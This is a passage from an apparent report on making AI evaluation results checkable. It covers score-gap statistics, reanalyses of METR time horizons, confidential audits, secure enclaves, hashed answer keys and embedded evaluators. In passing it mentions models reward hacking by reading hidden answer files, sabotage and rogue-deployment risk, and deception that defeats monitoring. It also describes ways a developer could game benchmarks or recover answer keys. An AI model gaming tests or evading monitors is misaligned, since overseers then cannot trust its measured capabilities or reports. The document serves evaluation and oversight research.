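| Neither solves | 11 | 0 |
| Total scores | 83 and 87 | 83 and 87 |
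| Standard error of the gap (points) | 2.8 | 5.5 |

If only the first model solves b tasks and only the second solves c, out of n tasks, the standard error of the gap is

√((b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²) / √n

In one example, two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and the first fails 17 while the second fails 13. If item-level results show that 6 tasks were failed only by the first model and 2 only by the second, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.08 − 0.0016)/10 = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The totals alone allow up to 30 disagreements, because the models could have failed entirely different tasks. Someone who had only the totals would probably treat the two results as independent and calculate a standard error of 5.0 points.

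The lead isn't statistically significant in either case. But if the same pattern continued, about 190 tasks would be enough to confirm a four-point lead in the first case, and about 720 in the second.

METR calculates the confidence interval for each model on its time-horizon chart separately. Much of the width comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in a comparison, and METR notes that the error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller. Readers of the chart often miss this. For example, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the intervals as too wide to separate GPT-4 from the obviously more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

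For example, METR compared GPT-4o's scores task by task and found that it performed significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect, even though the 95% confidence intervals for its time horizon overlap heavily (4.2 to 18.1 minutes on Vivaria and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes on Inspect).

Readers can also use the table to spot odd tasks. On one public AI research task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. When METR excluded all its public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Training on the public tasks could explain the drop, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

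### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The right error margin depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all the questions that could have been in the set).

For the first repair model, one run measures benchmark accuracy with a standard error of 2 points, because only 16 of the results can change between runs. The same run's standard error for generalized accuracy is 3.8 points, because another 100 tasks might be easier or harder. Unlimited runs would reduce the first error to zero but the second only to 3.2 points.

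Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives margins of error that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions.

Keller and colleagues also tested a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this kind of model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution. Every AI model's answers then help estimate how hard each question is.

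The method was applied to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the AI models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI, so either AI models and people struggle with different questions or some of the labels are wrong.

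The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task and more between runs on the argument task.

The narrower margins require more assumptions, though the method offers ways to check some of them. Generalized accuracy is also meaningful only if the questions represent a larger set. That is doubtful for many tests, including METR's, which had no rigid criteria for adding tasks.

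### Reanalyses of METR's time horizons

METR has released outcomes for all 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, although only about 15% of the tasks are public. Each row of the data lists the model, the task, the run, whether the run succeeded, how long the task takes a human expert, and whether METR timed people to get that figure or estimated it.

#### The growth rate held

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), almost exactly METR's estimate of 131 days.

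The data are much less informative about the future. Moss found that four growth curves fitted about equally well. If the doubling time stays constant, models will have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a month by about September 2028. If growth accelerates along a quadratic curve, they will reach that point by about November 2027. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the dates are July 2032 with a constant doubling time and December 2029 with the quadratic curve. The curves still fitted about equally well after Moss added results for models going back to 2019, which a METR researcher had suggested would help rule some of them out.

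#### Some individual horizons moved

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. One of their models is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, α is the AI's ability, β sets how quickly success falls with difficulty, and f is a flexible curve that all the AIs share. They fitted the model to 26 AIs and found that f is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a 30-minute task is therefore not much harder for an AI than a two-minute one. An increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, even though METR's chart shows them as equal steps.

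This substantially changed the estimates for six AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs. Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Their models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, mostly because of the mid-range AIs. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend.

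They also found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs on one task had the same result in every run, whereas the baseline method would predict about 60%. Repeated runs therefore add less information than independent runs would.

METR's estimates for the strongest models are also sensitive to how the curve is fitted. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. METR tried several other curves, including one that an outsider, Gus Hamilton, had fitted to its data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, usually within METR's wide confidence intervals.

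#### The 80% horizon is unsettled

The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. METR originally put it at about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length. This estimate is lower because some tasks are much harder than others that take people equally long.

A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model had given recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's estimate was lower because it treated guesses about task length like measured times. Moss acknowledged that the public data include too little information about how long tasks take humans to settle the question, so the result depends heavily on prior assumptions.

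METR had released only the average time people took on each task. Using the times of individual attempts, it estimated that 80% were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, although METR is very unsure of this. Outsiders couldn't have measured those errors properly from the averages.

Comparisons with people are even more fragile. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon of more than 800,000 years, but warns against over-interpreting the number and concludes that such projections need better human baselines.

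*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of public models. Outsiders would need the same kind of table to check those results in the same way.

### A common format

METR's data are unusually easy to reanalyze because they come from one evaluator in one format. Results from different evaluators are much harder to combine. *Every Eval Ever* proposes a common format and a public repository for them. By May 2026 the repository had more than 200,000 overall results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats. Reuel and colleagues used it for their study of missing settings.

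Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the score means. The last item matters because programs can calculate the same metric in different ways. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, and programs can calculate it per token or per word. Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 5.5 when calculated per token and 8.8 when calculated per word, even though its predictions were the same.

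An optional second file holds the item-level results, including prompts, answers, scores and, for agents, tool calls. Converters can create both files from the logs of Inspect and two other popular evaluation packages, if the logs contain the necessary details. If two sources report different scores for the same model, the repository keeps both. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record, so they have to publish corrections separately.

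The project accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. This makes the repository large but limits what people can do with it. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% identify the service that ran the model. A common format also can't supply item-level results that the evaluator never released.

### What a table of outcomes can't show

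If the scoring script passes ten faulty repairs, the table will list ten successes, and every reanalysis will include them. An outsider might become suspicious if weak models passed a task that strong ones failed, but not if the script passed nearly every model. The evaluator could also leave out some runs, and outsiders could notice the missing rows only if the evaluator had said how many runs it planned.

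A reanalysis also can't establish that the tasks measure the right thing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the realism of METR's tasks and also objects to HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the longer tasks. Refitting the same outcomes can't resolve those objections. Nguyen and Fithian state that they assume the tasks are representative and the human times are sound.

### Publishing results for private questions

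A table of outcomes can help a developer raise its score even if it omits the questions. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published task information to show that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. The topics were also public, so a developer could train on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Solving one or two more tasks would significantly increase the model's time horizon.

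On a multiple-choice test, published item-level results can reveal the answers. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can see each question and the model's choice. If the results list that choice as correct, the developer knows the answer. If they list it as wrong, the developer can rule out that option and try another with the next model.

Coded task names in a random order make this harder, but the developer might still match rows to its own logs if the table included exact times or token counts. The evaluator could publish the following instead:

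| Information | What outsiders could do with it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A code for each task | Compare models on the same tasks | Use codes that don't describe the task |
| A code for each group of similar tasks | Calculate error margins that allow for related tasks | Don't name the group |
| Topic | See whether one subject accounts for the result | Use a few broad categories |
| Difficulty, such as human time | Compare success on easy and hard tasks | Give a range, and say whether it is measured or estimated |
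| Outcome of each run, before and after human review | Apply a stricter or more lenient rule on cheating | Delay publication if the outcomes could reveal answers |
| Technical errors and exhausted budgets | Separate interrupted runs from ordinary failures | Use general categories, not error messages |

These precautions limit what outsiders can check. If the evaluator published only a range for each task's length, outsiders couldn't calculate time horizons as precisely. If the evaluator changed the codes with each release, developers would find it harder to piece together the answers, but outsiders couldn't compare a new model with an old one task by task. For the repair test, the evaluator could keep the same codes and label the tasks only by difficulty and type of software. If every model failed task 47, outsiders could recalculate the scores without it, but they would have to see the task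 to know whether it was unfair.

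## Checks by a second party that keep the material confidential

A second evaluator who has signed the same confidentiality agreement as the first could read task 47 of the repair test and judge whether it is unfair. The public would then learn the verdict without seeing the task.

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publishing safety details isn't enough, because many take an expert to interpret, and that developers have good reasons to keep many of them secret. They also argue that publication isn't necessary, because the public could rely on AI auditors the way investors rely on audited accounts without seeing a company's invoices. SWE-bench Verified supports the claim that publication isn't enough, since its tasks had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit of their faults. Whether the public can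 rely on auditors instead depends on whether anyone checks the auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to elicit, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
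| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to model internals, incident records and staff | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
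| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible, and they described the cost estimates as very uncertain. They regard METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

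The levels mainly describe how well an auditor can check a developer. A check on the auditor first appears at AAL-3, where an oversight body receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit. At AAL-4, several teams with no shared dependencies verify the findings separately. An AAL-1 audit may be the work of one small team, so its readers are in much the same position as readers of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

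### Redoing part of an audit

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include the reasoning behind each conclusion. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions. They also suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results. A second auditor could then tell whether the first had changed its rule on cheating after seeing the scores.

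They exempt techniques that are unique to the first auditor. This protects the auditor's secrets, but it could exclude the step that matters most. If a conclusion about a model's safeguards depends on a custom attack harness, like the one UK AISI built for GPT-5.5, a second auditor without that harness can't reproduce the conclusion.

A second auditor can re-perform just part of an audit. Suppose the first auditor relied on the score of 83 in the software-repair test, and 12 of the successes came from reading a hidden answer file. If the second auditor carefully read the step records of 20 randomly chosen successes, it would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 12, and would find three on average. If it found three, it could publish "We examined 20 of the 83 successes and rejected three" without revealing any tasks. To find out whether the harness was too weak, it would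 have to run the model again, which is possible only if the developer kept the checkpoint.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would show how much auditors' conclusions vary, roughly as σ_L measures the spread in scores between evaluators.

Evaluators in the EU have tried a form of second-party review. The European Commission told lawmakers that a network of evaluators had peer-reviewed third-party assessments at a workshop (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*). The Commission planned to use the reviews in drafting rules on how to evaluate models, but it had no plans for more workshops.

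### An overseer of auditors

If developers choose who redoes an audit, they can choose someone friendly. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards, accredits auditors and inspects their work. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay higher salaries than a government agency and so compete for experts. Brundage and colleagues list re-performance as one way it could inspect an audit.

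The overseer could come under the influence of the industry it oversees. To reduce that risk, Brundage and colleagues would give it several sources of funding and reserve a significant share of its board for people from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members.

The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would have experts outside the AI companies evaluate whether the companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) welcomes the bill because it would create a market for independent verification. A market would probably increase the number of auditors, but it wouldn't necessarily make them careful, as the example of Enron's outside auditor shows.

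### Another closed circle

Critics object that confidential checks only move the public's trust from one closed group to another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds that some names recur across the boards of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, including a METR board member who had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Many of the organisations also grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and funds much of the work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for the same ties.

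The overlap extends to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI. All four organisations could gain work or influence if developers had to commission audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against conflicts of interest. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. Audit firms would avoid depending on one client. Other fields commonly set the warning threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from a single client, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. They also want to train academics as auditors, which would bring in people from outside the present group.

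Most of these rules deal with money and careers. They do less about shared beliefs, which could lead two honest auditors to make the same mistake. People with opposite views about AI risk should be able to agree on whether a model opened a hidden answer file, but they may well disagree about whether AI agents "plausibly" had a motive to start a rogue deployment, as METR concluded. For judgements like that, the second auditor should come from a security company, an accounting firm, a university department or another organisation with no ties to the first.

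The objection is therefore a good reason to choose second auditors from outside the circle, but a weaker reason to have no second auditor, since readers would then have to trust the first one alone.

### When both sides have secrets

A second evaluator may be willing to run a test and still be unable to, because the first evaluator won't release the questions and the developer won't release the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give a precise definition of this kind of problem. Let P be the information that one party wants to keep private, and R the information that it needs from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem if

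P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something the other wants to keep confidential. In the software-repair case, the evaluator needs to run a model whose weights the developer wants to protect. The developer may want to see the tasks before it accepts a bad score, but the evaluator wants to keep them out of training data.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements mostly protect developers. Evaluators also need to keep their methods and metrics secret so that developers can't game them. A developer has an incentive to submit one version for testing and sell another, so evaluators need to know which version they are testing. The developer could identify it with an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about how the model works.

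### How a double-blind evaluation works

In a double-blind evaluation, the model answers the questions inside a secure enclave. The manufacturer put secret numbers in the enclave's chip, and the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, so even the company that operates the machine can't read the contents.

The chip also produces an attestation, which is a signed hash (digital fingerprint) of all the software it is running. Before sending anything secret, each party can compare the attestation with the hash of the software it agreed to.

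*Double Blind Evals* sets out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and the code that analyses the answers.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions.
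5. Each uploads its real material and its code, blacking out any parts of the code that are trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The sixth step solves the problem that neither party wants to run code it can't read, since the code might copy its secrets. Even secret code consists of public elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. If every operation on the list is harmless, the other party can approve a combination of them without seeing it.

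### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute tried an early version of the method on material that was already public. They used GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows of a biology dataset. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* announced the first test with confidential material, in which outsiders evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave.

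AVERI ran one evaluation with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and tested whether Gemini would help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and other harms. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Both evaluations used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined that manages the uploads and approvals.

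According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

AVERI still had to trust several things:

- **Google's code.** Rewriting the model to use only public functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the approved list didn't cover all of it. Google told AVERI about this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.
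- **Google's verification.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.
- **The enclave's operating system.** Google publishes its source code and expected hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy to confirm them, because the build uses private signing keys.
- **The chip makers.** Nobody outside Intel and NVIDIA can fully check the lowest layers of their hardware and software.

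In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model. That weakens the usual argument for trusting an enclave, which is that the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against a customer. There is no sign that Google abused its position, but a sceptic has to trust it in three roles. A test on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would be more convincing. Google would then have to rely on the enclave to protect its weights, as AVERI relied on it to protect the prompts.

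*Double Blind Evals* puts the technology's computing overhead below 5% and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. However, Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor, and the largest models would need a cluster of enclaves. An agent that needs the internet would also be difficult to test on a machine designed to let no data out.

An enclave could let a second evaluator reproduce the software-repair result without giving the developer the tasks. The evaluator would need evidence that the enclave held the same weights as the first test used, and that customers use the same version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove which model a test had run on while revealing only the final result. For many tests, that would be a mistake. If METR had received only a total score for GPT-5.4, without step records, its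 reviewers couldn't have found the reward hacking that roughly halved the estimate.

### Hashed answer keys

A hash is also useful without an enclave. An evaluator can publish the hash of its answer key before a test and later show the key to a second evaluator in confidence. The second evaluator can recompute the hash to confirm that no answers have changed.

This method's weakness is that people can guess short answers. If the evaluator publishes a separate hash for each multiple-choice answer, a developer that knows the format can hash A, B, C and D and see which one matches. If the answer is a whole number below a million, an ordinary computer can try every possibility almost immediately.

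A single hash for the whole key is safer, but a developer can sometimes still work out the key. A key to 100 questions with four options each has 4¹⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to try. But a developer that has seen the questions can start from its model's answers. If 95 of those are right, the key differs from them on only five questions. There are about 18 billion ways to change five answers (75 million sets of five questions, times 3⁵ ways to change the answers in each set), and a good graphics card could try them all quickly.

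The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the key before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until the check. This doesn't work if the evaluator wants anyone to be able to mark their own answers against the hashes, because they would need the string too. Hashes can't be used to mark software repairs, because two correct repairs are rarely identical. For the repair test, the evaluator could instead hash the hidden tests and the step records.

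### How much access a second evaluator needs

A second evaluator will often get less access than the first. It may have only an API, for example, when the first could study the model's internal activity. Whether it can make up for this with more questions or more computing power depends on the claim, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

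For three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks as detectors and varied three resources:

- **access**, from the model's final answer, through its raw scores or word probabilities, to the activity of its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output)
- **data**, the number of queries or transcripts
- **computing power**, measured by the size of the detector.

The measure of success for the two detection tasks was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

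| Task | Models tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries cut the average error by 0.04–0.10 with all but the smaller detectors. More access cut it by only 0.01–0.03 |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | With final answers alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 whatever the data and computing power |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer |

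A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the difference between the shares of men and women it recommends for a job. An auditor can estimate this gap from the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's genuine response to a different one. An auditor might ask about one job applicant and receive the model's verdict on another. The verdict looks plausible, so the auditor can't detect the switch from final answers alone. Adding raw scores raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

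For lies, nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 to AUROC on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With Mistral's model, however, deeper layers kept helping, and more transcripts could make up for having no hidden layers. The detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, more access made the detectors worse, possibly because they had learned details specific to the training examples.

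A second evaluator with only an API can therefore check a claim about a model's answers well, including a fairness gap or the score of 83, if it can afford enough queries. More queries alone can't settle whether the developer is substituting answers. If the first evaluator used hidden layers to detect lying and the second finds no sign of it in the text, the second result is only weak evidence against the first. Giving the second evaluator access to one hidden layer might be a good compromise, since it would expose less of the developer's technology than full access.

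These conclusions are tentative. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and the lies came from a benchmark in which researchers had instructed the models to deceive. The study's charts of the trade-offs between resources show the best of 64 runs at each setting, which makes the detectors look somewhat better than they typically were. But Goyal and colleagues point out that someone with better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

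### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators have the most access because they work inside the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

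More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on how to do this credibly, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions, and they do different amounts to make findings checkable:

| Condition | Does it help others check the findings? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on the findings | Only indirectly. Editorial control lets an evaluator publish details but doesn't require it to |
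| Developers embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements | Yes, if at least two of them examine the same claim |
| Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and developers allow the release of evidence after limited, temporary redaction | Yes, for anyone who reads the report |
| Developers can't retaliate against evaluators, whose funding is secure | No. It makes evaluators more independent |
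| Evaluators get the same access as senior employees | Only if a second evaluator gets it too. Otherwise it helps one evaluator check the developer |

A developer could meet the second condition without any finding getting a second check. The signatories want several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", so a developer could give biology to one, cybersecurity to another and loss of control to a third. Each would be an expert in its area, but the evaluators would have little to disagree about.

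The third condition is the most useful to outsiders, and developers have resisted it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for its first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners and welcomes the agreements, but concludes that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

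Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify each one and report the outcome publicly. This would make a second check easier. If a developer claimed that its monitoring covered every AI agent inside the company, a second evaluator would know what to test, even if the first evaluator's evidence stayed secret.

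The second evaluator would still need access, and the letter doesn't require developers to preserve the tested models or to let one evaluator see another's records. OpenAI could start by asking two of its existing assessors to examine the same claim without consulting each other, and letting both publish their conclusions.
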